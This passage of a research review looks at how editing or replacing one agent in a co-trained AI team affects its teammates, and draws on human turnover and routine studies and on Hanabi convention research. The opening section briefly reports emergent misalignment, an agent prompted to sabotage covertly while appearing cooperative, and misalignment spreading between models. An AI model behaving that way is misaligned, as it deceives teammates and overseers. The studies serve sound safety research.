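Training on examples of the behaviour a developer wants to keep can help preserve it. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025), training two models to stop refusing requests in one area also made them misbehave in unrelated areas. Adding a small set of examples from the affected areas largely restored their behaviour. CARVE's penalty works on a similar principle, and both methods require the developer to know which behaviour needs protection.

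Limiting which parameters can change may not be enough. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a small set of directions in a model's internal activity that accompany broad misbehaviour. Blocking those directions in the activity during fine-tuning reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, but blocking them in the weight updates reduced it only to 26.6%. This result suggests caution about edits that rely on restricting weight changes, although CARVE chooses its directions differently and also trains a replacement.

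Some side effects may be predictable. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded models' internal activity on test questions before narrow fine-tuning, and found they could use it to predict which questions would later produce worse answers. A developer could use such predictions to choose what to test, but they cover only one model's answers and don't include how its teammates would respond.

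### When the edited model works in a team

The closest experiment on a team of language models used prompted agents that had not been trained together. In *Investigating the Adaptive Robustness with Knowledge Conflicts in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Ju, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave programming problems to a project manager, three coders and an agent that ran the code. They edited one of the coders to give it a false belief about Python, such as that `distinct()` removes duplicates from a list.

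A single edit made little difference. With Llama 3.1 8B, the team solved 30.7% of problems before the edit and between 28.9% and 31.2% after it, depending on the editing method. Ju and colleagues attribute this to the team repairing itself by finding other solutions. But even before the edit, the code did not use the relevant piece of knowledge in 62% to 78% of attempts, so the false belief often had little chance to do harm.

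After ten edits to the coder's weights, only 62% of attempts produced any code file, compared with 99% after one edit. When the researchers put ten false facts in the coder's prompt instead, 97% of attempts still produced one. The weight edits had probably damaged the coder more generally, which then disrupted the team. The share of problems solved fell only from 29.9% to 28.4%, so most of the missing files would have contained wrong answers anyway.

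Teammates may notice a changed agent and still fail to compensate. Heo, Kim and Suh (2026), in *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, used a hidden prompt to make one of four Overcooked players misbehave while continuing to talk cooperatively. One version of this player left ingredients on distant tables. Its teammates eventually named it in 97% of episodes, but they named it and described the problem in the same message in only 31%. Telling the agents to look harder for a culprit helped with this player but cut the output of teams with no bad member by 37.5%. These agents had not trained together.

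Testing the edited model alone would not be enough to predict how the team will behave. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found that models that behaved safely alone could behave less safely in a team, partly because each agent was less likely to check for problems affecting the whole system. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) reports that bad behaviour can also spread through conversation without further training.

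Retraining the teammates can also pass on unwanted traits. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a model fine-tuned on insecure code generated sequences of numbers. Training another model on those sequences could make it misaligned too, even after the researchers had filtered out numbers with negative associations. If a developer trains teammates to imitate an edited agent's output, checking that output for harmful content may not prevent unwanted traits from spreading.

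Information removed from one agent can also return from shared records. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which researchers deleted secret test phrases from an agent's stored conversations. They could still extract some of the phrases from summaries made before the deletion, until they deleted or blanked out those summaries too. In a team, another agent's messages or memory could restore the information in the same way. The survey found no study that jointly tested removal across plans, tool outputs, shared memory and independent agents. No one appears to have fine-tuned one member of a co-trained language-model team on a narrow task and then measured how its unchanged teammates behaved.

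## What happens to a human team when one member is replaced?

Researchers have swapped members of human teams in laboratory experiments for decades, but this evidence is only indirect for AI agents, for two reasons. People notice a newcomer, ask questions and change how they work within minutes, whereas an agent with frozen weights keeps the policy it learned. A human newcomer also brings different knowledge and skill from the person who left, so a team's results can change even if its members coordinate as well as before.

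### Knowing who knows what

People who work together for a while stop trying to remember everything themselves. In an office, one person may handle tax and another the suppliers, while their colleagues remember only whom to ask. This arrangement is a transactive memory system, which Argote and Ren (2012) describe in simple terms as knowledge of "who knows what".

Lewis and Herndon (2011), in *Transactive Memory Systems*, consider that description incomplete. They say the system's structure consists of each member's own knowledge and a shared understanding of who knows what. The system also has processes for storing and retrieving information. When a letter about tax arrives, for example, the others pass it to the tax specialist, who remembers its contents and supplies them when someone needs them. Each exchange refines the shared understanding, and because the others rely on the specialist,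 the specialist learns more about tax and they learn less.

A group organised like this holds more knowledge than one in which everybody learns the same things, and it can find that knowledge quickly. Lewis and Herndon recount a 1995 experiment in which groups assembled an electronic device. Groups whose members had trained together remembered the task, coordinated and performed better than those whose members had trained separately. This comparison resembles the one between self-play and cross-play scores.

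When a member leaves, the group loses what that person knew, and the remaining members' understanding of who knows what becomes outdated. A co-trained AI team whose agents have separate weights could have both problems. If all the agents share one set of weights, the knowledge stays in the network, and the main danger is that the agents' habits no longer fit together.

Those habits can also persist after a teammate is gone, whereas a person who hears that the tax specialist has left can update their map at once. The generator that Zeng and colleagues trained kept leaving difficult answers unfinished even when its evaluator was no longer there to send them back.

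### When old members carry on as before

A strong transactive memory system can become a handicap when only part of the group changes. Lewis, Belliveau and colleagues (*Group cognition, membership change, and performance*, 2007) tested this with laboratory groups performing an assembly task. Some groups kept all their members, some exchanged one member, and some changed completely. The groups with one new member did worse than both other kinds, according to a summary by Argote, Aven and Kush (*The Effects of Communication Networks and Turnover on Transactive Memory*, 2018).

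This is surprising, because a group that exchanges one member keeps most of its shared experience, while a wholly changed group keeps none. But the old members kept dividing the work as before. They expected the newcomer to fill the departed member's role and tended to ignore the newcomer's other skills. For example, they might leave the wiring to the newcomer because the previous member always did it, even if the newcomer was better at something else. Members of a wholly changed group had no old arrangement with one another to fall back on. Lewis and Herndon, who both worked on the experiment, attribute the poor results to errors in how members exchanged and used knowledge, not to gaps in the map itself.

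The old members behave much like frozen teammates, which also keep acting as if the old agent were still there. The success of the wholly changed groups probably doesn't carry over to AI teams. Human strangers know that they have no agreement yet, but agents from separate training runs still act on the conventions from their own run, as the Hanabi agents of Hu and colleagues did. An AI team assembled entirely from separate runs would therefore probably do worse than a trained team with one replacement, which is the opposite of the result for people.

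In a supplementary study, the problem disappeared when coaches asked the old members to pause and reflect on the group's knowledge before starting. These groups outperformed groups whose membership had not changed, though part of that advantage may have come from the pause itself, which might help a stable group too.

A developer could try something similar with language models by having each agent write down what it expects from the changed agent, then letting the changed agent correct the list. This could work for a division of labour that the agents can describe. It would be less likely to help with a habit like that of Zeng and colleagues' generator, because an agent may be unable to report such a habit and may continue it even after the others have corrected its description. No one appears to have tried this method with a co-trained team.

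### Does it matter who can talk to whom?

Argote and colleagues suspected that the harm from replacing a group member depends on who can communicate with whom. They had 109 four-person groups build a small program with a graphical tool that almost none of the members knew. The members sat in separate rooms, where they could all see and edit the program but could communicate only by instant message. In the fully connected groups, all members could message each other, which gave six channels. In the centralised groups, three members could message only a central member, which gave three channels.

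Each person received special information about one component of the program, without knowing that the others had information about different components. The groups practised together for 30 minutes. In 67 of them, a newcomer then took over the position of a randomly chosen member. The newcomer had the same training and special information but had missed the practice.

The groups then had 30 minutes to write the program, and most also had five minutes to suggest new features. Finally, the members answered a 15-item survey that measured the strength of their transactive memory system. The table gives the group averages. The averages for errors and new features are approximate because they combine the regression coefficients with the averages that Argote and colleagues report.

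| Group | Errors | New features | Transactive memory score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, stable | 2.1 | 5.2 | 55.1 |
| Fully connected, one member replaced | 2.9 | 3.9 | 52.4 |
| Centralised, stable | 2.8 | 3.4 | 50.9 |
| Centralised, one member replaced | 1.2 | 4.8 | 52.9 |

Replacing a member added 0.72 errors in connected groups and removed 1.59 in centralised ones. This difference of 2.31 errors, about 0.8 of a standard deviation, is statistically significant. For new features, the corresponding difference is 2.64, about one standard deviation.

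Connected groups made 0.72 more errors with turnover, but the standard error of that increase is 0.86, so it could easily be chance. Centralised groups improved with turnover, by a little over twice the standard error of the improvement. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the effect of turnover depends on the network than that turnover harms connected groups.

Argote and colleagues explain the pattern by how each kind of group organises itself. In a stable connected group, members can learn directly what the others are good at and adapt the work to those strengths. Nobody writes this arrangement down, so a newcomer can't see it, and the old members tend to leave the newcomer out. In one connected group, an old member asked whether someone was working on the task, and another replied that the newcomer seemed to be doing something random.

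A centralised group has an obvious rule, which is to send everything to the person in the middle. Each channel also carries more traffic because there are fewer channels. Old members of these groups sent the newcomer a much larger share of their messages. When the newcomer took the central position, one of the others explained that the newcomer's job was to pass messages between them.

Replacing the central member did no more harm than replacing an outer one, with averages of 1.22 and 1.23 errors. But the experimenters assigned the positions at random, and the practice lasted only half an hour. In a real organisation, the person at the centre often has experience that the others lack.

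It is harder to explain why centralised groups improved when they lost a practised member. Argote and colleagues suggest that newcomers bring new ideas, although in this experiment they had the same special information as the people they replaced. Stable centralised groups also had the weakest transactive memory, so they had less of it to lose, and the arrival of a newcomer seems to have made people talk more. Argote and colleagues estimate that more frequent communication made transactive memory stronger in centralised groups than in connected ones, by 0.57 standard deviations among groups with a newcomer and 0.22 among stable groups. These estimates are less reliable than the comparison of errors, because members answered the survey after finishing the tasks, and a group that had done well may have rated its teamwork more generously.

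Many teams of language models are similarly centralised, with one agent handing out work and collecting the results. The human findings are only a weak reason to expect such teams to tolerate replacements, because much of the benefit seems to have come from old members writing more to the newcomer. A frozen agent will do that only if its policy or prompt already leads it to.

A rule is more likely to carry over to a new agent when the workflow itself makes the rule clear, because the agent can then fill the role without having learned its predecessor's habits. Joint training can undermine this advantage because the central agent can develop a private code with each of the others, and replacing the central agent would break all of those codes at once.

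### Separating skill from fit

The newcomers in that experiment had missed the practice, so their lack of skill could account for some of the extra errors in connected groups. In the terms of the two-lever game, the comparison mixes a change in capability with a compatibility loss. Separating them requires newcomers who are as practised as the people they join.

*Cultural Conflict and Merger Failure* (Weber and Camerer, 2003) used a design close to this one. Two people received the same 16 pictures of offices. One, the manager, learned which eight to select and in what order, and had to describe them so that the other, the employee, could pick them out. Both earned more if they finished quickly. The pair played 20 rounds, swapping roles after each one.

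The pairs soon developed private codes. One pair first described a picture in several sentences, including the number of people, their clothes and the charts on their computers. A few rounds later they called it "PowerPoint". Another pair called the same picture "Guy hunching". The average time fell from 249 seconds in the first round to 48 in the twentieth.

Weber and Camerer then merged two pairs. A manager from one pair now described the pictures to two employees at once, the familiar partner and someone from the other pair, for ten more rounds. They repeated this with 11 sets of pairs:

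| Rounds | Average time (seconds) |
|---|---|
| Last five before the merger | 52 |
| First after the merger | 130 |
| First five after the merger | 111 |
| Sixth to tenth after the merger | 61 |

Every one of the 11 merged groups was slower in its first five rounds than the pairs had been in their last five. The newcomers had practised the same task for the same 20 rounds, so a lack of skill can't explain the slowdown. Group size is also an unlikely cause, because five groups that had three people from the start were as fast as the pairs. Most of the slowdown must have come from codes that did not match. This experiment is the closest human equivalent of cross-play, although the newcomer joined a pair instead of replacing one of its members.

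The familiar employee slowed down too, taking 114 seconds in the first round after the merger, while the newcomer took 146. The manager had to give longer descriptions for the newcomer, which also delayed the familiar employee, who already knew the code. By the fourth round, each employee took about 80 seconds.

By explaining and learning, the human groups had recovered about 85% of the time they lost by the last five rounds. A frozen AI manager would instead keep saying "PowerPoint", so its old partner would stay fast and the newcomer would keep guessing. For AI agents that stop learning after release, the first round after the merger is therefore a better guide than the average over all ten. An aligned swap avoids some of this difficulty by teaching the new agent the old code before it joins.

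The participants also tended to underestimate the loss. Before the merger, they saw the full record of both pairs' times and estimated how long the merged group would take. Their estimates averaged 69 seconds, but the actual average was 86, and 33 of the 43 estimates were too low. Like a self-play score, each pair's record showed how well its members worked with each other, but not that the two pairs' codes were different.

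After the merger, people tended to blame each other. Employees who had joined a new manager rated the manager's ability at 4.8 out of 9, compared with 6.7 for their old partner. The manager and the familiar employee also rated the newcomer lower, on average, than they rated each other, even though they recognised that the newcomer had the harder task. A developer could make the same mistake by concluding that a new model is weak when its teammates were trained to use a different code. Testing the new model with partners trained to work with it would help show which explanation is right.

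### The same surgeon in different hospitals

Field data can separate skill from fit by following one person through several workplaces. Huckman and Pisano (2006) did this with cardiac surgeons in *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance*. A surgeon's results at a hospital improved significantly with the number of operations the surgeon had recently performed there, but operations at other hospitals made no significant difference. They conclude that surgeons' performance "is not fully portable across hospitals" (quoted in the blog Healthcare Economist, 2009).

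Surgeons' practice at one hospital did not help them equally at others, which suggests that it improved more than their general skill. Huckman and Pisano suggest that surgeons become familiar with a particular hospital's assets, but call their evidence for this explanation preliminary. Those assets could include equipment and procedures as well as colleagues, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of teamwork. Hospitals might also send more patients to surgeons who already have good results there, which would produce some of the same pattern.

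The study did not involve replacing anyone, but it supports the idea that a good record elsewhere does not establish how well someone will perform in a new team. This also holds for AI agents, but unlike a surgeon, who keeps learning about a hospital with every operation, an agent with fixed weights and no lasting memory will be no more familiar with its teammates after a thousand tasks than after the first.

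### Knowing a role and knowing a person

People can understand what a role requires without knowing the habits of the person who fills it. Bedwell (2019), in *Adaptive Team Performance*, measured these two kinds of shared knowledge separately. In the experiment, 165 students in 60 teams handled patients, records and complaints in a simulated emergency waiting room. Some teams lost a member and received a replacement who had already worked on the same simulation in another team. Others lost a member and received no replacement. Stable teams of each size served as controls.

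Changes in membership affected the two kinds of knowledge differently, and each kind was related differently to how well the teams adapted. These relationships also varied with how Bedwell measured agreement between members, and each condition had only 15 teams, so the details are uncertain. The distinction is still useful for AI teams. A new reviewer can meet the expectation that reviewers check the units by following a job description, but knowledge that the old reviewer ignored the units when the answer was short may not apply to the new one.

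### Evidence from many teams

*Team tenure and team performance* (Gonzalez-Mulé, Cockburn and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of earlier studies and found that teams whose members had been together longer tended to perform better. It is unclear whether staying together improves performance, since people may also be more willing to stay in a successful team.

*The Role of Team Receptivity to Newcomers* (2019), another meta-analysis, found that teams more receptive to newcomers performed better, and so did their newcomers. Teams were more receptive if they had changed members before, if the newcomer was competent, and if the organisation had activities to help new people settle in.

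A developer can't use these averages to estimate how much an AI team will lose from a replacement. The averages combine the effects of skill, familiarity and motivation, and they come from teams that were free to adapt. A receptive human team can learn to use a newcomer's unfamiliar habits, but frozen agents can only respond to those habits with the policies they already have.

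## Why do organisational routines break or survive when one part changes?

*Organizational Routines*, a Michigan State University website for researchers, defines a routine as a repetitive, recognisable pattern of interdependent actions that several people carry out. Clearing a cheque at a bank is one example. The members of a co-trained AI team also repeat linked actions, so research on routines may help explain what happens when one member changes. This evidence is indirect because it concerns people and companies, and the main studies below cover changes to a tool or product rather than the replacement of a person.

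### Skill, truce and pattern

Imagine a small shop where a clerk sorts the day's orders by street, a packer packs them in that sequence, and a driver loads the van with the first delivery nearest the door. Then the clerk starts sorting by size instead.

In their 1982 book *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter gave two explanations of what holds such a routine together. One is skill. Each person has practised their part until it takes little thought, and each action cues the next. If this is right, the packer and the driver will probably carry on as before, and the parcels will be in the wrong order until both people have practised something new.

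The other explanation is that a routine is a truce. In *Routines and Other Recurring Action Patterns of Organizations* (Cohen, Burkhart and colleagues, 1996), Winter describes how people may once have fought openly over their work, though the conflict is mostly over by the time an observer arrives. Suppose the driver once refused to re-sort parcels and the others gave way. The clerk's new system could restart that argument, even though the technical change is small. A bigger technical change might cause less trouble if it left everyone's duties alone.

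Feldman and Pentland (2003), in *Reconceptualizing organizational routines as a source of flexibility and change*, challenge the view that routines mainly make organisations rigid. They distinguish a routine's ostensive aspect, the general pattern people have in mind, from its performative aspect, what particular people do on a particular day. People use the pattern to guide their actions, and their actions gradually alter the pattern. In the shop, everyone knows that orders go out by noon. The packer might notice the odd sequence, re-sort the parcels that morning, and suggest a better arrangement the next day. The routine would survive in a slightly different form.

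A simulation supports the idea that a routine can outlast the people in it. *The role of transactive memory in the formation of organizational routines* (Miller, Choi and Pentland, 2014) simulates workers who look for others with the skills a task needs and remember whom they found. In the simulation, the sequence of actions can stay the same while the workers who perform it keep changing. This shows only that a routine can survive this way under the model's assumptions.

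The two views have since moved closer together. In *Applying organizational routines in understanding organizational change* (2005), Nelson, Winter and two colleagues accept that routines often take effort to perform and that some important causes of change are closely connected to the routines themselves.

The skill account seems to fit a co-trained team with frozen weights best. Agents that share one reward have no competing interests to settle, so the truce account explains little about them. They can follow a general pattern only if a prompt or workflow states it, or if they learned to adapt during training. We should therefore expect the unchanged agents to carry on as before, like the packer and driver.

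### A card game that produces routines

*Organizational Routines Are Stored as Procedural Memory* (Cohen and Bacdayan, 1994) describes an experiment that used a two-player card game to create routines in the laboratory. *Routines, Hierarchies of Problems, Procedural Behaviour* (Egidi, 1994) describes the rules and a repeat of the experiment in which 32 pairs played 40 hands each.

The game uses the 2, 3 and 4 of hearts and the 2, 3 and 4 of clubs. Each of the two players holds one card, which the other can't see. Two cards lie face down, and two lie face up in positions called "Up" and "Target". The pair has to get the 2 of hearts onto the Target. On each turn, a player swaps their card for one on the board or passes. One player, the Colourkeeper, may swap with the Target only if the two cards have the same colour, and the other, the Numberkeeper, only if they have the same number. The players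 can't talk, and they earn a larger joint payment if they finish sooner.

Egidi lists the moves that pairs made from one starting deal. The 3 of clubs was on the Target, the 2 of clubs was in the Up position, and the Colourkeeper held the 2 of hearts. Neither player could finish at once, because the Colourkeeper may not put a red card on a black one. At least four pairs used each of these two sequences:

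| Turn | Through the 3 of hearts | Through the 2 of clubs |
|---|---|---|
| 1, Colourkeeper | Passes | Swaps the 2 of hearts for the 2 of clubs |
| 2, Numberkeeper | Picks up the 3 of hearts | Picks up the 3 of hearts |
| 3, Colourkeeper | Passes | Puts the 2 of clubs on the Target |
| 4, Numberkeeper | Puts the 3 of hearts on the Target | Picks up the 2 of hearts |
| 5, Colourkeeper | Puts the 2 of hearts on the Target | Passes |
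| 6, Numberkeeper | – | Puts the 2 of hearts on the Target |

Each sequence is a convention. Suppose a Colourkeeper who always uses the first sequence is paired with a Numberkeeper who always uses the second. The Colourkeeper passes and waits for the 3 of hearts to reach the Target. The Numberkeeper has picked up that card but is waiting for the Colourkeeper to play the 2 of clubs. Two people would soon realise something was wrong, but two frozen policies could keep waiting. This follows from the rules of the game, not from an experiment.

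Cohen and colleagues report that the players' set sequences grew longer with practice. Cohen (2012), in *Perceiving and Remembering Routine Action*, adds that experienced players got their next card ready while waiting for the move they expected from their partner. This made them faster, but it also meant each player had begun to rely on the other's next move before it happened.

Cohen lists three properties of the routines in this and similar experiments. The players acted quickly, their skill faded slowly, and they sometimes used a practised sequence where it did not fit. These properties match procedural memory, which people use to ride a bicycle. It works quickly, needs little attention and lasts a long time, but people find it hard to put into words and may apply it to situations that only look familiar. Declarative memory, which holds facts and events, fades sooner and is easier to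 describe. Cohen and Bacdayan therefore infer that each player stores their own part of the routine as procedural memory.

Cohen and Bacdayan inferred this from the players' behaviour, so other explanations remain possible. Egidi argues that players could not memorise whole sequences, because the cards can be arranged in too many ways. He thinks they learned a few simple rules, such as "look for the 2 of hearts" or "show your partner the card they need", and rebuilt the sequence each time. He notes that his experiment could not establish whether the players were aware of these rules. If they were, a player could explain them to a new partner, and the routine would be easier to repair than Cohen and Bacdayan's account suggests.

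Winter makes a related distinction between routines and rules of thumb. A manager can pass on a rule such as "spend 6% of sales on research" in one sentence, but a bank teller would struggle to describe every step of a practised transaction. A written rule is therefore more likely than a routine to survive a change of staff.

### Why old habits outlast their use

A routine can persist because it worked in the past. Levitt and March (1988) explain in *Organizational Learning* that an organisation becomes more likely to use a routine after it succeeds and less likely after it fails. Joint training strengthens an agent's actions in much the same way. When circumstances change, an organisation has to experience some failures and connect them with the old routine before dropping it.

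Familiar surroundings can also trigger a habit that people have good reason to suppress. Cohen retells a story from the Cuban missile crisis, in which Soviet soldiers landing at Havana had orders to wear civilian clothes to avoid notice. They wore the clothes, but the order left the rest of their routine in place, and on the dock they formed ranks and marched away.

Objects can hold part of a routine too. Cohen and colleagues write that an organisation may keep a routine in its members' memories, the special terms they use, their tools and computer systems, and practices such as keeping archives. People often find that a routine changes after they replace a tool or material with a supposedly equivalent one. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the old tool may have reminded people what to do.

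Xie and colleagues found direct evidence of a similar problem in co-trained AI teams. When they swapped in a newer model, differences in format caused about two-thirds of the immediate loss.

### A new clamp in the operating theatre

In conventional heart surgery, the surgeon closes the aorta, the main artery from the heart, with a clamp. A newer method, minimally invasive cardiac surgery, uses a balloon inside the aorta instead. Edmondson, Bohmer and Pisano (2001), in *Disrupted Routines*, studied 16 hospitals adopting the newer method.

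The balloon did the same job as the clamp, but the surgeon could not see or feel it directly. Surgeons now depended on colleagues to read the monitors and speak up, so they had to work as members of the team instead of mainly giving orders. *Learning new technical and interpersonal routines in operating room teams* (Edmondson, Bohmer and Pisano, 2000) identifies the precision of the conventional routine as a barrier to learning the new one. Team members already knew how to operate, but they had to relearn how to work together.

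The researchers did 165 interviews over five months in 1998. They also ranked the hospitals by how successfully they had adopted the method, using clinical data on all 669 operations (about 42 per hospital) that the hospitals performed with it in their first six months. They report striking differences between the hospitals, although every one had a leading cardiac department with excellent results. Skill in the old routine was evidently not enough to make the new one work.

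Edmondson and colleagues divide the process into four steps: choosing the team, practising, running early trials, and reflecting on them. The successful hospitals motivated the team through the way they chose its members. They designed the practice sessions and first operations so that people felt safe speaking up and trying new behaviour. Afterwards, team members discussed what had happened, which helped them agree on what they were doing and improve it.

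These findings show which steps accompanied success, but they do not prove that the steps caused it. Nobody assigned hospitals to methods at random, and a well-run department might both hold better practice sessions and adopt new technology more easily. The steps also occurred together, so the study cannot separate their effects. Edmondson (2003), in *Speaking Up in the Operating Room*, treats correlations from the same 16 hospitals as a test of whether an explanation is plausible, not as conclusive evidence.

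An unchanged agent in an AI team can lose information it relied on when someone replaces another part of the system, just as the surgeons lost the sight and feel of the clamp. The comparison is weaker for the remedy, because practice and reflection helped people who could change their behaviour, and frozen agents cannot change theirs.

### Components and the links between them

Henderson and Clark (1990), in *Architectural Innovation*, provide a way to describe what happened with the balloon. A component is a physically distinct part that performs a definite function, and a product's architecture is the way its components work together. Engineers need to know about both. Henderson and Clark use the distinction to classify changes in a product, and illustrate most of them with a maker of large ceiling fans:

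| | Links stay the same | Links change |
|---|---|---|
| **Basic designs of the components stay the same** | Incremental: a more powerful motor | Architectural: a portable fan |
| **Basic designs of the components change** | Modular: a digital telephone dial in place of an analogue one | Radical: central air conditioning |

The portable fan still has a blade, a motor and a control system. But the motor now sits in the room beside the blade, so the motor's size, the blade's dimensions and the housing's weight affect one another in new ways. Henderson and Clark stress that these categories are matters of degree, and that a change in one component, such as in its size, often triggers an architectural change.

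Companies can easily miss a change of this kind because their knowledge of the links is built into their habits. The motor and blade engineers meet every week because their parts used to interact in certain ways. Engineers also learn which information they can ignore and which solutions to try first. These habits save time while the links stay the same, but they can keep engineers from noticing that the links have changed.

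One carmaker designed a bonnet in a stronger steel that allowed thinner panels. The engineers used their usual methods, which had always worked with ordinary steel, although no one knew quite why. In tests, the new bonnet shook with the engine's vibrations.

Henderson and Clark draw their main evidence from a two-year study of the companies that made photolithographic aligners, machines that print circuit patterns on silicon wafers by shining light through a patterned mask. They interviewed more than 100 people and collected sales and research costs for every product developed between 1962 and 1986. In the early contact aligners, the mask touched the wafer during exposure and could damage it. Proximity aligners left a small gap between the mask and the wafer.

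Kasper Instruments, which supplied about half of the market for contact aligners in 1973, treated the proximity aligner as a small extension of its existing product. It slightly modified the mechanism that separated the mask from the wafer. That mechanism had little effect on print quality in a contact aligner, because the mask and wafer were pressed together during exposure. In a proximity aligner, it had to hold the mask at an exact distance from the wafer and perfectly parallel to it, and its ability to do so also depended on how it fitted with the rest of the machine.

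When customers complained about accuracy, Kasper blamed errors in wafer processing, because those had been the main cause of trouble with its contact aligners. Its engineers then examined a rival machine from Canon using their old criteria, overlooked its redesigned gap mechanism, and called it "merely a copy" of their own. Kasper's sales declined until it left the industry in 1981. Henderson and Clark acknowledge other causes, including manufacturing problems and frequent changes of management.

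The same thing happened to one market leader after another:

| Generation of aligner | Leading company and share of sales | Share of the previous generation's leader |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | Cobilt, 44% | – |
| Proximity | Canon, 67% | Cobilt, none listed |
| Scanning projection | Perkin-Elmer, 78% | Canon, 21% |
| First-generation stepper | GCA, 55% | Perkin-Elmer, 10% |
| Second-generation stepper | Nikon, 70% | GCA, 12% |

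These are shares of all sales up to 1986, when the newest machines were still early in their commercial lives, so the last row is the least certain. A larger problem is that Henderson and Clark chose the industry partly because it offered several examples of the effect, and they classified each change after they knew which companies had lost. The case histories support their account of why companies failed, but don't show that anyone could have used the categories to predict the failures.

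### Is an update to one agent local?

In these terms, an update to an agent is local if it leaves the agent's links with its teammates unchanged. Applying the idea to AI is an analogy, but it corrects the natural mistake of judging an update by how much of the agent has changed. Even a one-line prompt edit may be architectural if it alters when the agent asks for help, while replacing the whole model may be a modular change if the new model gives the other agents everything they relied on.

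Besides the format of an agent's messages, its teammates may rely on how often it acts, how quickly it responds, or which mistakes it tends to make.

Zeng and colleagues tested this directly in co-trained teams by replacing a trained evaluator with a fixed rule. The rule that sent back unfinished answers was far simpler than the evaluator, but it preserved the link that mattered in the teams of larger models. In the team of smallest models, the generator had also relied on the evaluator for answers, and the rule broke that second link.

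The replacement rule was identical in all three teams, so a developer could not have judged from the rule alone whether the change was local. That depended on what each generator had come to need from its evaluator. Like the carmaker's engineers, a developer may have no written record of that need, because the team acquired it through practice.

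## Can agents be trained to tolerate changes in their teammates?

A developer who can't list everything that one agent needs from another can instead train the agents to need less. The agents can learn to avoid arbitrary conventions, so that changing one of them breaks less, or to recognise which convention a partner follows and adapt to it. Adapting doesn't require new training after release, because a network with a memory of the current episode can change how it acts as it sees more of its partner, even though its weights stay fixed.

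The evidence is indirect because researchers test these methods with agents from separate training runs, hand-written programs or people, not with edited versions of former partners.

### Joining a team of strangers

Ad hoc teamwork is the problem of designing an agent that can join teammates it does not control and has not trained with. Stone, Kaminka and colleagues set it as a challenge for AI research in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (2010). Their examples include rescue robots that arrive at an earthquake from different places, and a trading program that must work with older programs nobody can change any more.

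They also proposed a way to compare two candidates for such a role. The tester picks a task and a team that can do it to a minimum standard, then replaces one randomly chosen member with each candidate in turn. The candidate with the higher total score over many tasks and teams is the better ad hoc teammate.

Each trial replaces a team member with a newcomer, but the procedure compares the newcomers only with each other. To measure how much a replacement lowers the team's score, the tester would also have to record the original team's score.

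In the challenge, only the newcomer has to adapt. Stone and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which an expert and a learner take turns pulling one of three levers. The expert knows the average payoff of each lever. The learner can't pull the best one, and always pulls whichever of the other two has paid more so far. The expert may help the team by sometimes pulling a worse lever to show the learner what it pays. A developer who owns the whole team can also train the agents that stay to tolerate a newcomer.

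### Training without arbitrary conventions

Hu and colleagues designed other-play to stop agents from relying on choices that a stranger could equally well make differently. A relabelling, φ, renames the situations, observations and actions of a game without changing its rules or rewards. Ordinary joint training maximises J(π₁, π₂). Other-play maximises the average return when a random relabelling changes the partner's policy:

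J_OP = average over φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂))

In their game, nine levers are worth 1 point each and a tenth is worth 0.9. Relabelling can swap the nine with each other but not with the tenth, because its payoff differs. If both players have settled on the third lever, the relabelled partner is equally likely to pull any of the nine, so the average return is 1/9, or about 0.11. If both settle on the tenth, relabelling changes nothing and they earn 0.9.

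Mixing the two choices doesn't help. If each player pulls the tenth lever with probability x and otherwise one of the nine, the average return is

0.9x² + (1 − x)²/9

The expected score is about 0.25 when x is one half and highest when x is 1, so other-play chooses the tenth lever. The two agents then score 0.1 less with each other, but each scores 0.79 more with a stranger trained the same way.

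In Hanabi, the relabellings are the 120 ways to rename the five colours. During training, each player sees the colours under its own random renaming, so a red hint can't acquire a private meaning that a blue hint lacks. Hu and colleagues added this to the two kinds of agent they had already trained:

| Training method | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
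| SAD with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with card prediction and other-play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Cross-play scores improved greatly, and self-play scores hardly changed. The best of these agents also played with 20 members of a board game club, none of whom knew how it had been trained. They averaged 15.75 points with it, compared with 9.15 with an agent trained in the ordinary way. The other-play agent had also learned to predict which cards were playable, so the difference may not be due to other-play alone.

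Other-play removes only the conventions that relabelling would disrupt. One agent trained with it still used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which works under every relabelling because it treats all the colours alike. The developer also has to supply the list of relabellings, and it is hard to see what that list would be for a team that writes code. Other-play would probably not have kept Zeng and colleagues' generator from learning to leave difficult answers unfinished, because that habit was not an arbitrary choice between equivalent labels.

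*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) removes private meanings without needing a list of relabellings. The agent interprets every past action as if a fixed policy, π₀, had chosen it, and plans as if everyone will follow the new policy, π₁, from now on. If π₀ acts at random, a hint conveys only its meaning under the rules.

For example, suppose one card in five is playable, and a partner from ordinary training hints at 80% of playable cards and 10% of the others. After a hint, the probability that the card is playable rises to 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.08), or two-thirds. Under off-belief learning, the agent interprets the hint as if it came from a random partner, who would hint at both kinds equally often, so the probability stays at one in five, apart from anything the card's colour implies. The agent still learns to give useful hints, because it expects its partner to act sensibly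 on the information they state.

Hu and colleagues prove that, in turn-based games of limited length, this procedure has only one possible result for a given π₀ and a given amount of randomness in the agent's choices. In principle, agents from separate runs are therefore fully compatible, although real networks only approximate this result. In Hanabi, the method scored 20.92 in self-play, about 3 points below agents that use conventions. Repeating the procedure with π₁ in place of π₀ can recover some of those points, because it lets agents draw inferences from a partner's sensible behaviour.

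A teammate trained this way should not misread a partner whose hinting habits have changed, because it never relied on those habits. It would still perform worse if the partner stopped acting well on plain information. The protection also lasts only as long as developers train updates by the same method, since ordinary joint training could bring private conventions back.

### Learning to recognise a convention

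The other approach leaves conventions in place and trains an agent with many partners that follow different ones. Suppose the two-lever game is played for ten rounds and both agents see each result. An agent that always pulls A scores 100 points with its old partner and nothing with a partner that has switched to B. An agent that starts with A and changes levers after a miss scores 100 with the old partner and 90 with the changed one.

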